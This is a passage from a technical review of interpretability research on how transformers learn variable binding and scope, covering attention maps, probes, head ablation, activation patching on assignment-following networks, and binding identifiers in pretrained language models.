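Their explanation for the better results on copying is that a network writing a string can look up one input position at a time and use the input and its own output as external memory, whereas a classifier has to do everything in a single pass. Reducing a lambda term is also mostly copying, so a network could do well on terms with new names because it copies well, but still make mistakes wherever it has to match a variable to its binder.

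### Two ways of being right

Some competing procedures, unlike those discussed so far, give the same answer on every input. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained transformers to track the state of 19 automata, simple machines that change state with each input. The simplest one holds a single bit, and its inputs are "toggle the bit" and "do nothing". You can find its final state by updating the bit after every input, or by counting the toggles and checking whether the total is odd. Both methods are correct for inputs of any length.

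Liu and colleagues call a method a shortcut if it needs far fewer layers than there are inputs. Such a shortcut can be exactly right, unlike the letter trick that T5 learned. Counting the toggles is one such shortcut, because a single attention layer can add them all up.

For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new strings of 100 inputs. Liu and colleagues then varied the proportion of toggles, which had been one half in training. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half, and was lowest on strings with unusual numbers of toggles. A network that counts toggles would be expected to fail this way, because it has to learn from examples which totals are odd, and a random string of 100 inputs nearly always contains between 35 and 65 toggles. LSTMs, which update their state after each input, remained perfectly accurate, as did transformers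 trained to write out every intermediate state and to favour recent symbols. A network that tracks scopes by counting the open ones might fail in the same way at unfamiliar depths.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, report a case in which the answers themselves gave nothing away. They trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a clock face with 59 hours. The networks usually placed the numbers on circles. On an ordinary clock, 10 would be at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees, and there are two ways to get from there to the answer, 1 o'clock:

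- The "Clock" method adds the angles. This gives 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. It requires multiplying coordinates, as in cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.
- The "Pizza" method takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies at 15 degrees, and doubles its angle. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

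The Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. A network can get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three it was 91.4 per cent. The complete Pizza network and the Clock network both had 100 per cent accuracy on the validation data.

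How strongly a network favours the right answer should depend on the distance between the two numbers if it uses the Pizza method, but not if it uses the Clock method. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means that distance matters a lot. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.

Later researchers dispute that the two original networks use different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined the inputs to the neurons after the attention layer in both networks. In each, the neurons that belonged to one circle formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. Adding two points on a circle, as the Pizza method does, produces this shape. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both networks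 use the same algorithm and that the Clock method does not arise naturally in training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one method in both networks, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

The networks are not interchangeable, because the measured difference between 0.17 and 0.85 still needs an explanation. Whether they run two algorithms or two versions of one depends partly on how detailed the description is. Accuracy could not have settled the dispute, because both methods can get all 3,481 pairs of numbers right. Find-and-replace and capture-avoiding substitution are easier to tell apart, because they give different answers on some terms.

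### Attention maps

An attention map shows how strongly each position attends to every other position. Experiments with brackets cast doubt on using such a map to judge whether a network has learned the scope rule. A variable may attend strongly to its binder even though the network hasn't learned the rule, and the network may have learned the rule without such strong attention.

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that predict closing brackets. In the intuitive solution, which Yao and colleagues constructed, a head attends to the latest bracket that is still open. Wen and colleagues proved that if the first of two layers passes on only each bracket's type and depth, the second can use very different attention patterns and still predict perfectly at any length. Under some further technical assumptions, the attention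 pattern has to satisfy only one condition, which they call balance and which requires the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket to cancel out.

Even a head that attends equally to everything can satisfy this condition. Suppose the string is [ ( ) { and each closing bracket contributes the exact opposite of its opening bracket. The round brackets cancel, which leaves a square bracket at depth 1 and a curly one at depth 2. The feed-forward network picks the deeper one and predicts }. The prediction correctly closes the last open bracket, even though the attention map is uniform. Networks that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed in this way were more than 99 per cent accurate.

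Networks trained without constraints on their attention rarely learned the intuitive pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, nested up to four deep, and all of them reached at least 97 per cent accuracy. They then took 40 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and measured the sum of squared differences between their attention maps on one string of 16 brackets. The average difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for maps filled with random numbers. The average fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer's output to each bracket's type and depth, so much of the variation probably came from differences in what the first layers computed.

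Inspecting a weight matrix does not necessarily show what a network computes. Wen and colleagues also proved that two networks can share any one weight matrix and compute different functions. Their proof builds both networks from a large random transformer by deleting different weights outside the shared matrix, so it shows that such pairs can exist but not whether training tends to produce them.

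With lambda terms, too, a network could find the open scopes by letting the contributions of closed ones cancel, and then no head would attend from a variable to its binder. Attention maps would therefore have been a useful addition to Flach and Lamb's work, but they would not have proved the claim that self-attention suits the lambda calculus.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal vectors, for example to predict which binder a variable belongs to. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain enough information to work out the answer. But the network itself may not have worked out the answer, and may not use it.

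A probe can mislead when variables are named alphabetically. The third binder is always c, so the probe only has to learn that c means 3, and it can read the letter from the vector that enters the first layer. It could succeed even on a network with random weights. Random names would remove this clue. It also helps to train the same probe on an untrained network, or on arbitrary labels, and see how much worse it does.

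A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the network may store the information in a form that a small classifier cannot read. Wen and colleagues note that probing results often depend on the choice of architecture and task. More fundamentally, a probe only reads the vectors, so it cannot show whether the network uses what the probe found. Testing that requires changing something inside the network and observing the effect on its answers.

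### Removing the heads that look right

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared what attention heads look at with what happens when they are gone. One of the tasks was a simple form of variable binding. The prompt gives the home cities of two people and then asks for one of them, as in "Anna lives in Paris. Paul lives in Rome. Anna lives in". In three language models with about a billion active parameters each, Xu picked the five heads that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the correct city. Xu then replaced the output of these heads with its average over all 500 prompts, which removes whatever they contribute to a particular answer. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent and the changes in percentage points:

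| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 49.0 | 79.0 | 91.0 |
| Without the five selected heads | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
| Without five random heads from the same layers | −7.6 | +6.0 | about −6 |
| Without the heads that attend to the previous token | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |

In Pythia, removing the five heads that seemed to retrieve the answer raised accuracy from 49.0 to 86.4 per cent, and removing any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five were mainly "attention sinks", heads that direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. In OLMo, the selected heads helped with the task as a group, although one of them hurt performance. In OLMoE, the selected heads had little more effect than random heads.

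Xu tried to repair the method by excluding attention sinks from the selection. This seemed to work in Pythia, where removing the five selected heads lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. In OLMo, removing the newly selected heads had almost no effect, because accuracy had depended on the excluded heads. In OLMoE, removing them raised accuracy by 3 points.

The result for Pythia is striking but not ideal as evidence. Pythia was already bad at the task, so it may be a poor place to look for heads that perform binding. The selected heads also distinguished only weakly between the cities, with 30 to 40 per cent of their attention on the correct one and 20 to 34 per cent on the wrong one. Xu points out that this is the study's only clear case of selected heads that hurt a task.

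A second task avoids the first two problems. In sentences like "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna", and Pythia did so 90.4 per cent of the time. Its most selective head gave the correct name about 20 times as much attention as the other name. Yet removing the five most selective heads raised accuracy by 7 points, while removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 82. Xu's explanation is that earlier layers had already computed the answer by the time the selective heads attended to the name.

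Those heads did contribute, however. Removing a different group, which attends to the repeated name, caused a 33-point drop, and removing both groups together caused a 53-point drop. The selective heads may act as a backup that matters only when another part fails. Removing one group at a time can therefore miss a contribution, which is one of several limits of interventions.

Xu's results show that attention patterns are a reasonable starting point for finding the heads that matter, but researchers still need to test those heads causally in each model. The task covers only a small part of what a calculus requires, because no name in it has two meanings and no scope ends.

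### What broad success can show

One could reply that accuracy is better evidence of rule learning than this suggests. A shortcut works because it matches regularities in the training data, so it should fail on data that lacks them. If a network keeps giving right answers on longer terms, new names and different kinds of terms, any shortcut that could explain those answers has to be more and more elaborate, and eventually the rule itself becomes the simplest explanation.

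The evidence mostly supports this reply. Changing the test data exposed the counting networks and also Zhang and colleagues' deduction network, which was almost perfect on one sample of problems and close to guessing on another. Wen and colleagues tested networks on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training, and found that the further a network's internal workings were from balance, the worse it tended to do. When networks were penalized during training for changing a prediction because irrelevant matched brackets came first, they moved closer to balance and became more accurate on long strings. Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs revealed more about the mechanism here than the attention maps did.

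A test has to differ from the training data in ways that would expose a shortcut. Only lambda terms with name clashes can distinguish a network that renames variables from one that doesn't, so a few of them are more useful for this than a million new terms without clashes. If a network gets 20 out of 20 terms with clashes right, one can be 95 per cent confident that its accuracy on terms of that kind is at least 86 per cent. Such tests are therefore strongest as evidence when researchers know which shortcuts to worry about. Success on many kinds of terms also makes unknown shortcuts less likely, but it is hard to say by how much.

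### Terms that would tell procedures apart

For the lambda calculus, the main suspects are known, and short terms can separate them:

| Term | Task | Correct result | Result of a faulty procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (λx.(λx.x) x) y | One step | (λx.x) y | (λx.y) y if it ignores shadowing, (λx.x) x if it matches each variable to the nearest λx on its left |
| (λx.λy.x) y | One step | λz.y | λy.y if it never renames |
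| (λx.λy.x) z | One step | λy.z | The same, as there is no clash |
| (λx.x x)(λy.λz.y z) | Normal form | λz.λw.z w | λz.λz.z z if it never renames |

The first term is especially useful because three procedures give three different results after one step. The task has to stop there, because the program that ignores shadowing reaches the correct normal form, y, if it continues. The third term is a control for the second, since a network that gets both wrong probably has a more general problem than capture.

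If a name never occurred in training, the network's vector for it is still random, so failure on that name is weak evidence about whether the network learned the scope rule. A fairer test would use names that occurred in training as free variables but never as binders. A copying test is another good control, because a network that cannot copy a new name will fail on a lambda term that contains it, even if it handles binders correctly. Işık and colleagues trained networks to copy random strings and then tested them on longer strings with more symbols than in training, where their random vectors for names worked perfectly.

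Deeply nested terms tend to be long, so the effects of depth and length also need to be separated. A fair test would include terms of a familiar length with more binders around a variable than in training, and long terms with little nesting. If the model makes errors only on the deeply nested terms, trouble tracking scope is the likely reason.

Passing all these tests would rule out find-and-replace and nearest-binder matching, at least up to the sizes tested. The network might still rename binders, as in Selinger's sixth clause, or convert names to something like de Bruijn indices and choose new names only when writing the answer. Both methods are correct on every term, so distinguishing them would require experiments on the network's internal vectors.

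## Interventions on small transformers trained to follow variable assignments

Researchers have done detailed experiments on internal vectors using lists of assignments such as a = 3 and b = a, a much simpler formal system than the lambda calculus. To find the value of b, a network has to match names and follow a reference from one line to another.

### Activation patching on a short program

The last line of this program asks for the value of b:

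```
a = 3
c = 7
b = a
#b:
```

A transformer that reads from left to right should answer 3. Suppose we want to know whether the value has reached the a in the third line by the time the vectors enter layer 7. Activation patching answers this with three runs:

1. Run the network on the program and note the answer, 3.
2. Change the first line to a = 5, run the network again, and save its vectors. The answer should now be 5.
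3. Run the original program again, but replace the vector at the a in the third line, just before layer 7, with the saved one. Let the remaining layers finish as usual.

If the third run gives 5, the vector at that position carried the value and later layers used it, since everything else entering layer 7 came from the program with a 3. If the answer is still 3, the value may not have reached that position yet, may have already moved on, or may also reach the end by another route. Repeating the third run for every position and layer maps the value's path. Patching the output of one attention head at a time shows which heads move it.

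Ablation can show that a network needs a component, but patching also tests what information the component carries, because the patched network should then give a particular new answer. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists studies that used patching to find where language models store facts, but also cites doubts about how reliably such methods locate a behaviour.

### A transformer that learned to follow chains

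In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Yiwei Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) used patching on a network they trained from scratch. Each 17-line program had 16 assignments followed by a query. The variables were the 26 letters and the values were single digits. Finding the answer took one to four steps. A four-step program might contain a = 8, b = a, g = b and k = g, then query k. The other assignments were distractors that formed separate chains or branched off the chain leading to the answer.

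Each line had a 30 per cent chance of assigning a number and otherwise referred to an earlier variable. In early experiments with simpler sampling, networks had learned shortcuts such as picking the value of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made a chain's chance of being extended proportional to the cube of its length. A chain of three assignments was 27 times as likely to be extended as a single assignment, so a program usually had long distractor chains too. They generated 500,000 programs, with equal numbers for each of the four distances, and kept 49,000 for testing. The network had 12 layers with eight heads each, vectors of 512 numbers, and 37.8 million weights.

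The network's accuracy rose in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and scored about 12 per cent. Around step 1,200, accuracy jumped to 56 per cent. The network got more than 90 per cent of programs right if the answer was on the first line and about 65 per cent if it was on the second, because it mostly gave the number it found in those lines. The first line always contains a number, since there is no earlier variable to refer to, and long chains tend to start near the top. In the third phase, accuracy rose to 99 per cent and eventually above 99.9 per cent, for all distances and all positions of the answer. This phase began at step 14,000 according to the paper's figures, but at step 34,000 according to its text.

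Five more training runs with different random starting weights went through the same phases. In another run, Wu and colleagues removed a tenth of the combinations of variable and number from the training data. The network did about as well on these combinations as on the others, so memorising pairs cannot explain its success.

### How the value moves

One of the test programs contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and asks for z. Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another digit and patched each position in turn. The value showed up in these places:

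1. at the 8 itself
2. at the b on the right of q = b
3. at the q on the right of z = q
4. at the z in the query
5. at the colon after it, where the network gives its answer

They then patched single heads, using only programs with the answer below the second line. The first step depended mainly on head 6.5 (layer 6, head 5) and less on 7.7. The second and third steps depended on 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4, and heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 moved the result to the colon. Head 8.3 contributed to both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network represents a value in much the same way throughout the chain.

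The network passes the 8 forward from line to line, so the line z = q already holds the value when the network looks up z. A person would probably work in the opposite direction, starting from z and looking up q, then b, to arrive at 8.

The model can match the b in q = b to the right line only if the vector at the 8 contains the name b as well as the value. Wu and colleagues looked for both in the vectors at the right-hand sides of the assignments. They reduced each vector to its 256 main directions of variation, then used simple classifiers to select the most informative ones. Ten directions were enough to identify the number, and 26 to identify the variable on the left. Swapping only the ten number directions between two programs had the intended effect in 92.17 per cent of cases, and swapping only the 26 name directions did so in 87.08 per cent.

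Each line therefore resembles a memory cell whose address is the variable's name and whose content is its value. Unlike Smolensky's tensor products, this network stores each binding at its own position, so it only has to keep a name separate from its value.

The network keeps track of variables, but it has no complete table of them at the line breaks. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors at these positions to predict the values of all variables at that point in the program. The probe for the best layer got 30.87 per cent of the assigned variables right and the complete state in 8.90 per cent of cases. These results alone could have suggested that the network does not track variables.

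Wu and colleagues suggest that the network saves computation by tracking only the relevant variables. This seems inconsistent with the left-to-right mask, which prevents the vectors in the first 16 lines from depending on the query. Those vectors would be identical if the same program ended with a query for a different variable. The network therefore presumably passes values along the distractor chains too, and selects the relevant value only at the last line.

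### Where the account is incomplete

The model still used the first-line shortcut at the end of training, while the second-line shortcut faded after the early phase. When the answer is on the first line, the number usually moves to the colon in layer 1 without going through the chain. Patching the colon's vector at layer 2 changed the answer in more than 80 per cent of these programs throughout training. When the answer is elsewhere, the step-by-step procedure overrides the shortcut.

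Wu and colleagues found signs of this mixture of methods, which the network's 99.9 per cent accuracy does not show, by testing it on programs with 2 to 25 lines. The network did well when the answer was on the second line or later. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. This is probably because the network's position encoding makes attention depend on distance. In the training programs, the first number is always 64 tokens before the colon, and each line added or removed changes that distance by four tokens.

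The path of the value is also less clear in four-step programs. The network answers them correctly, but patching stopped having an effect after the right-hand side of the second assignment in the chain. Elsewhere, Wu and colleagues describe the signal at later positions in three- and four-step programs as weak rather than absent. The value may take several routes at once, so that replacing it on one leaves the old value on the others. Patching several positions together would test this. So far, the evidence for step-by-step passing is good for chains of up to three steps but incomplete for four.

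On longer chains, the network remained accurate up to 13 steps, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. It cannot have followed the longest of these at one step per layer, because the value only starts to move around layer 6 of 12. It could have doubled the distance covered with each layer, but picking the number that most lines depend on may be easier. If these programs also had 16 assignments, this would give the right answer without following the chain. A 13-step chain would leave only three other lines, including the first two, so it would have to start on line 3 or 4 and take up almost every line below.

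Reassignment would be a mild test of shadowing. After a = 1, b = a and a = 2, the value of a is 2 but the value of b is still 1, so a network has to match each use of a variable to its most recent assignment. The published grammar allows a letter to be assigned more than once, but the description of the sampling leaves unclear whether this happened. The published examples assign each letter only once, and there are no separate results for reassigned variables. Even success on such programs would not show that a network can handle scope, because a reassigned variable never gets its old value back, whereas in λx.((λx.x) x) the outer x becomes available again once the inner scope ends.

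The task also has no function application, and its values are single digits, which an attention head can copy in one step, whereas beta-reduction inserts whole expressions. Wu and colleagues' network learned a general way to look up a name, which is only one part of substitution.

### Variables that feed an addition

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies a transformer small enough to explain almost completely. It has two layers with one attention head each, and a feed-forward network only in the second. The task combines variable assignment with addition modulo 59. For example, the sequence `b 17 a 42 + b 19 =` assigns 17 to b and 42 to a, so the correct output is b + 19, which is 36. There are 12 variables, and random padding shifts the assignments so that the network cannot rely on fixed positions.

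Exoo and colleagues found that the network works as follows:

1. In layer 1, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it and copies its name. The final = attends to the two items to be added and copies any variable names it finds there.
2. In layer 2, the = attends to the assigned numbers whose copied names match its own, and fetches those numbers. If an item in the addition is already a number, the = fetches it directly.
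3. The feed-forward network adds the two numbers.

The first two steps are a variant of an induction head, a common pair of attention layers that continues a text of the form "A B … A" with "B". To check the matching step, Exoo and colleagues calculated the layer-2 score for every pair of variable names directly from the weights. The scores were high when the two names were the same and low otherwise, as in the hand-built binding head.

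The network uses the same addition procedure for numbers and variables. When b is 3, the vectors that enter the feed-forward network for b + 4 and for 3 + 4 are almost identical. Exoo and colleagues isolated the last part of the network and fed it pairs of numbers directly, and it gave the right sum for 99.94 per cent of all pairs. This helps explain how the full network generalises. They had withheld about 30 per cent of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, so was b + 3 with b = 1. The full network got 99.4 per cent of these withheld cases right. It also scored 99.6 per cent on sequences with a variable on a side of the plus sign where it had never appeared in training.

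Addition is easier for the network than function application would be. If both items are variables, the = token holds both names and attends to both of their numbers, and the head returns a blend of the two. A blend is enough for addition because a + b equals b + a, but to distinguish f x from x f, a network would have to record which value came from which side.

Most of the evidence comes from weights, similarities between vectors, and probes. Exoo and colleagues did not patch vectors from one sequence into another. The lack of patching matters less here than in a large model, because with one head per layer there are few other routes a number could take. The variables also refer directly to numbers, so the network never has to follow a chain of variables.

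The network first learned to add plain numbers, over the first 5,000 training steps. Accuracy on variables then rose abruptly between steps 5,300 and 5,400. At the same time, the = token began to attend to variables in the addition, and each name began to match itself. Finally, around step 15,000, the network learned to handle the variable b on a side where it had never occurred in training. A second run also improved abruptly twice, but at different times, and k lagged behind instead of b.

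Exoo and colleagues also proved that training can produce the matching step very quickly in a simplified model. They assume that the first layer and the addition already work, that the vectors for different tokens are perpendicular, and that the second layer still attends mainly to plain numbers. After a single step of gradient descent, the main new term in the second layer's matching matrix is

Σᵥ Φeᵥ (Φeᵥ + p)ᵀ

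where eᵥ is the vector for variable v, Φ is the first layer's copying matrix, and p is the vector for the final position. The product of Φeᵥ with itself makes each name match itself. The part with p also raises attention to all assignments, but by the same amount for each, so it does not affect which name wins.

The proof requires the number of possible values and the sequence length to be much larger than the number of variables. The experiment had 59 possible values, a sequence length of 16, and 12 variables, so the second condition does not really hold. The theorem shows why training pushes towards name matching, but does not guarantee that one step is enough in the actual network.

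### Pointers in the two networks

Results from both networks support the idea that attention can act as a pointer from a variable to its definition. In the network of Exoo and colleagues, the pointer is visible in the weights and works for all 12 names. In the chain-following network, changing the name part of a vector has the intended effect, and a handful of heads move the values. In both networks, the pointer leads to the value's position, where the network has also stored the variable's name.

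The chain-following network differs from this picture in two ways. It replaces pointers with values as soon as it can, so each line ends up holding a number instead of a reference to the previous line, whereas a pointer in a computer program typically stays in place until the program follows it to its target. The network can also find an answer through the first-line shortcut, which doesn't use names.

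### Why binding comes late

Both networks learned something else before they learned to match names. In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) propose that such delays generally come from what they call gradient starvation, in which frequent surface patterns, such as semicolons and equals signs, produce large gradients early in training that overwhelm the smaller ones from links between variables and their definitions.

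The derivation starts from the shape of the loss, the error that training reduces. Near a good set of weights, the loss is roughly ½eᵀHe plus a constant, where e is the distance from the best weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient is then He. Along a direction where the loss has curvature λ, it equals λ times the remaining distance, so steep directions get larger gradients. Zhao and Du assume that syntax lies in steep directions and variable dependencies in flat ones, and that the remaining distance is similar in all directions. The sizes of the two parts of the gradient then have the ratio

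‖g_syn‖ / ‖g_sem‖ ≈ (λ_syn / λ_sem) · √(m_syn / m_sem)

where m is the number of directions of each kind. If syntax has 100 times the curvature and equally many directions, its part of the gradient is 100 times as large.

This explains slow learning better than it explains suppression. With plain gradient descent on such a loss, the error in each direction is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, independently of the other directions, where η is the learning rate. A steep direction can slow learning in a flat one only by requiring a small η.

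The second part of the derivation concerns attention and does involve suppression. If A is the attention weight on a variable's definition and s the score behind it, then

∂L/∂s = A · (∂L/∂A − Σₖ Aₖ ∂L/∂Aₖ)

The gradient for the definition's score is proportional to A, the attention the definition already receives. If a semicolon scores 5 points higher than the definition and dominates the softmax, A is about e⁻⁵, or 0.007. At 10 points higher, A is about 0.00005. A head that attends almost entirely to punctuation therefore learns almost nothing about the definition until its attention becomes less concentrated. The formula for ∂L/∂s is exact, but this conclusion assumes that one token dominates and that the terms in the brackets stay bounded. It also applies to each head separately, so a network could still learn binding through a head that attends more evenly.

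The third part describes what happens once a head escapes. Zhao and Du assume that the error signal is nearly independent of irrelevant context. Under this assumption, the average update to the head's matching matrix points towards μ_use μ_srcᵀ, the product of a vector for the variable's use and a vector for its source. They measure progress by how closely the gradient aligns with this product.

However, one such product is not enough to match names. It turns every score into (query · μ_use) × (key · μ_src), so all queries rank the possible definitions in the same order or in reverse. Such a head could learn to attend to definitions in general, but it could not match x, y and z each to its own definition. That takes a sum of products, one for each name, as in the theorem of Exoo and colleagues. Zhao and Du found a head in the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B whose matrix is close to a single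 product, with an effective rank of 1.19. The small remainder of the matrix might match names, or the head might only find definitions.

### Tests of the starvation account

Zhao and Du checked the curvature assumption by shifting Qwen along different directions. A shift of 0.2 raised the loss by about 1.4 in syntactic directions and by less than 0.2 in directions related to variables. But they tested a model that had already been trained, and the argument concerns early training.

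Small transformers were trained on programs such as "LET v1 = 5; RETURN v1". The gradients for variable tokens stayed small at first and then surged. Removing the gradients of punctuation tokens at the network's input sped up learning, as did leaving out the punctuation. These results fit the theory well. Adding noise to the gradients of variables slowed learning, but almost any theory would predict that. All reported runs used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much the timing would vary between seeds.

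In Pythia-160M, a language model with checkpoints saved throughout training, the alignment was near zero at first, spiked at step 5,000, fell again, and rose steadily from step 20,000. The main text describes the alignment as a measurement of gradients, but the appendix defines it using the weights. This difference affects how to interpret the rise, because weights show what the model has learned so far, while gradients show what it is about to learn.

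The theory also predicts that a model learns to point to the previous variable in a chain before it learns to fetch the final value, because every chain trains pointing, while any particular value is rare. Attention maps from Pythia-1.4B show a step-by-step pattern in English chains from early in training, and a weaker pattern in code that appears later. But Zhao and Du chose the attention head by its pattern at the end of training, and they did not patch it to test whether it carries the reference.

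Finally, they used the theory to design a training objective. They selected the eight heads that attended most strongly from variables to their definitions and added a penalty whenever these heads did not favour the definition over other tokens by a set margin. The test was to fill in a missing variable name in real code. These are the scores in per cent:

| | Llama, Python | Llama, JavaScript | Qwen, Python | Qwen, JavaScript |
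|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5 | 30.4 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| Without the eight heads | 26.5 | 27.1 | 85.3 | 82.1 |
| Without eight random heads | 29.5 | 30.0 | 88.2 | 86.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3 | 32.3 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| Fine-tuning for sharper attention | 35.1 | 33.3 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| New objective | 36.2 | 34.4 | 90.9 | 88.4 |

The selected heads matter more than random ones, though both models still work fairly well without them. Zhao and Du emphasise that their objective improves scores by more than twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning. That is true in all four columns, but the improvements are small, at 1.9 to 4.0 points compared with 0.3 to 1.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. Training that rewards sharper attention, without specifying where it should go, achieves 59 to 83 per cent of the new objective's gain. The new objective also gives variable names five times the usual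 weight in the loss, which could account for some of the rest.

Where the data did not mark definitions, Zhao and Du treated the first occurrence of a name as its definition and all later ones as uses. These labels are a problem for a formal calculus because, in λx.λx.x, they would train the heads to link the last x to the outer binder instead of the inner one that binds it.

Punctuation is unlikely to be the whole reason binding comes late. The assignments in Exoo and colleagues' task have no equals signs or commas, yet the network still learned addition first. Fetching a variable's number is of little use until the network can add it to something, and their theorem relies on addition already working. The chain-following network first learned a shortcut based on line numbers. The softmax argument might still apply there, with the first number in place of the semicolon, because a head that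 attends almost entirely to this number gets little gradient for attending to any other. Training the same network on programs in which the first line never leads to the answer would test this. If the shortcut causes the delay, the network should learn to follow chains earlier.

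## Interventions on pretrained language models

The two small networks above were trained on little besides variables. A language model is trained on ordinary text, where it must learn on its own to link a name in one sentence to a fact in another. Researchers have patched the internal vectors of language models, mostly on short English prompts, to find out how the models keep these links separate. Patching requires access to those vectors, so nearly all the models they used are open ones from 2023 and 2024.

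### Binding identifiers

Suppose a prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ends with a question about which city Bob lives in. The link between Bob and Thailand exists only in this prompt, so the model must store it in its vectors. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same identifier. Alice and France get identifier 0, and Bob and Thailand get identifier 1. To answer the question, the model retrieves the country with Bob's identifier.

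Their formula says that a vector is the sum of a content and a mark:

vector of person e in pair k = f(e) + b(k)

vector of country a in pair k = g(a) + c(k)

If this is right, one can isolate the marks by averaging. Feng and Steinhardt took the average vector of the second country over 500 prompts and subtracted the average vector of the first. The countries themselves cancel out and c(1) − c(0) remains. Adding this difference to the vector of France and subtracting it from the vector of Thailand should exchange the marks, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok. They did this in a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights and measured how often the answer still agreed with the prompt, in per cent:

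| Marks exchanged between | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 100 |
| The two countries | 0 | 3 |
| The two people | 0 | 1 |
| The countries and the people | 97 | 99 |
| The same, with random vectors of equal length | 97 | 100 |

The fourth row is the most interesting for a formal calculus. Exchanging the marks on both sides changes nothing, because only the match between them matters. In this respect, the marks behave like the names of bound variables.

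The marks also carry over between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the marks, which reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, and then put in marks from other prompts. For comparison, restoring the task's own marks gave 88 per cent accuracy and random vectors gave 31. Marks from prompts that listed all the people before all the countries gave 87 per cent, marks from questions about coloured shapes gave 71, and marks from a task with longer answers gave only 47. The model used a different mechanism for one question-answering task, so the identifiers are common but not universal.

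Two marks have to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them. When Feng and Steinhardt moved one mark close to the other, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing between two answers. A long list of pairs could also lower accuracy if the model had to fit many marks into a small space.

### The heads that fetch a value

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of a model that fetch a variable's value. They gave the model values for x and y and asked for the sum or the difference. They then searched 1,640 attention heads and feed-forward layers of LLaMA-13B for a small set that passes two tests.

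Suppose x is 43 and y is 21, so x + y is 64. Patching in the right components from a prompt where x is 53 should change the answer to 74. Components that hold the finished answer would also pass this test, so a second test patches from a prompt with the same values but a minus sign. Components that fetch x still deliver 43, so the answer should stay 64, whereas components that hold the finished answer would change it to 22.

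Davies and colleagues trained a mask to select components that pass both tests. It selected nine heads, mostly in the middle layers, and one feed-forward layer. Patching these ten components gave the expected answer in 84 per cent of cases on the first test and 82 per cent on the second. It worked about as well for multiplication, which was not used in the search. When the mask was trained on only the first test, it selected ten late feed-forward layers, which scored 93 per cent on that test and 11 per cent on the other. A patching experiment with a high success rate can therefore identify the wrong part of the network if its prompts do not distinguish between the hypotheses. The scores count only the first digit of each answer, and the training and test sets had 90 examples each, so the exact list of heads is less certain than the general finding.

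Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied what the heads use to find the value, with prompts that list the contents of seven boxes and ask about one of them. LLaMA-7B answered 66 per cent of these correctly, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Prakash and colleagues found a set of 72 heads that was enough for the model to still get 66 per cent right after they replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. When they kept 72 random heads instead, the model got none right.

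To find out what these heads carry, the researchers patched their outputs from one prompt into another. In the first prompt, a book is in box A, a cup is in box B and a computer is in box C, and the question is about box C. In the second, a document is in box X, a pot is in box Y and a cross is in box Z, and the question is about box X. If the heads carry a position, patching should change the second prompt's answer from "document" to "cross", because the first question is about the third object and the cross is third in the second prompt. By this test, about 70 per cent of the heads in two of the four groups carried a position. Another group then used the position to fetch the object.

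Two versions of the model with further training on arithmetic answered 82 per cent of the box questions correctly. Most of their ability came from the same 72 heads, which scored 72 to 73 per cent on their own. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the object-fetching heads from either version into the original LLaMA, the original matched that version's accuracy. Training on arithmetic had strengthened an existing mechanism. This may also partly explain why extra training on mathematics helped models infer the types of renamed programs.

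### Order as the identifier

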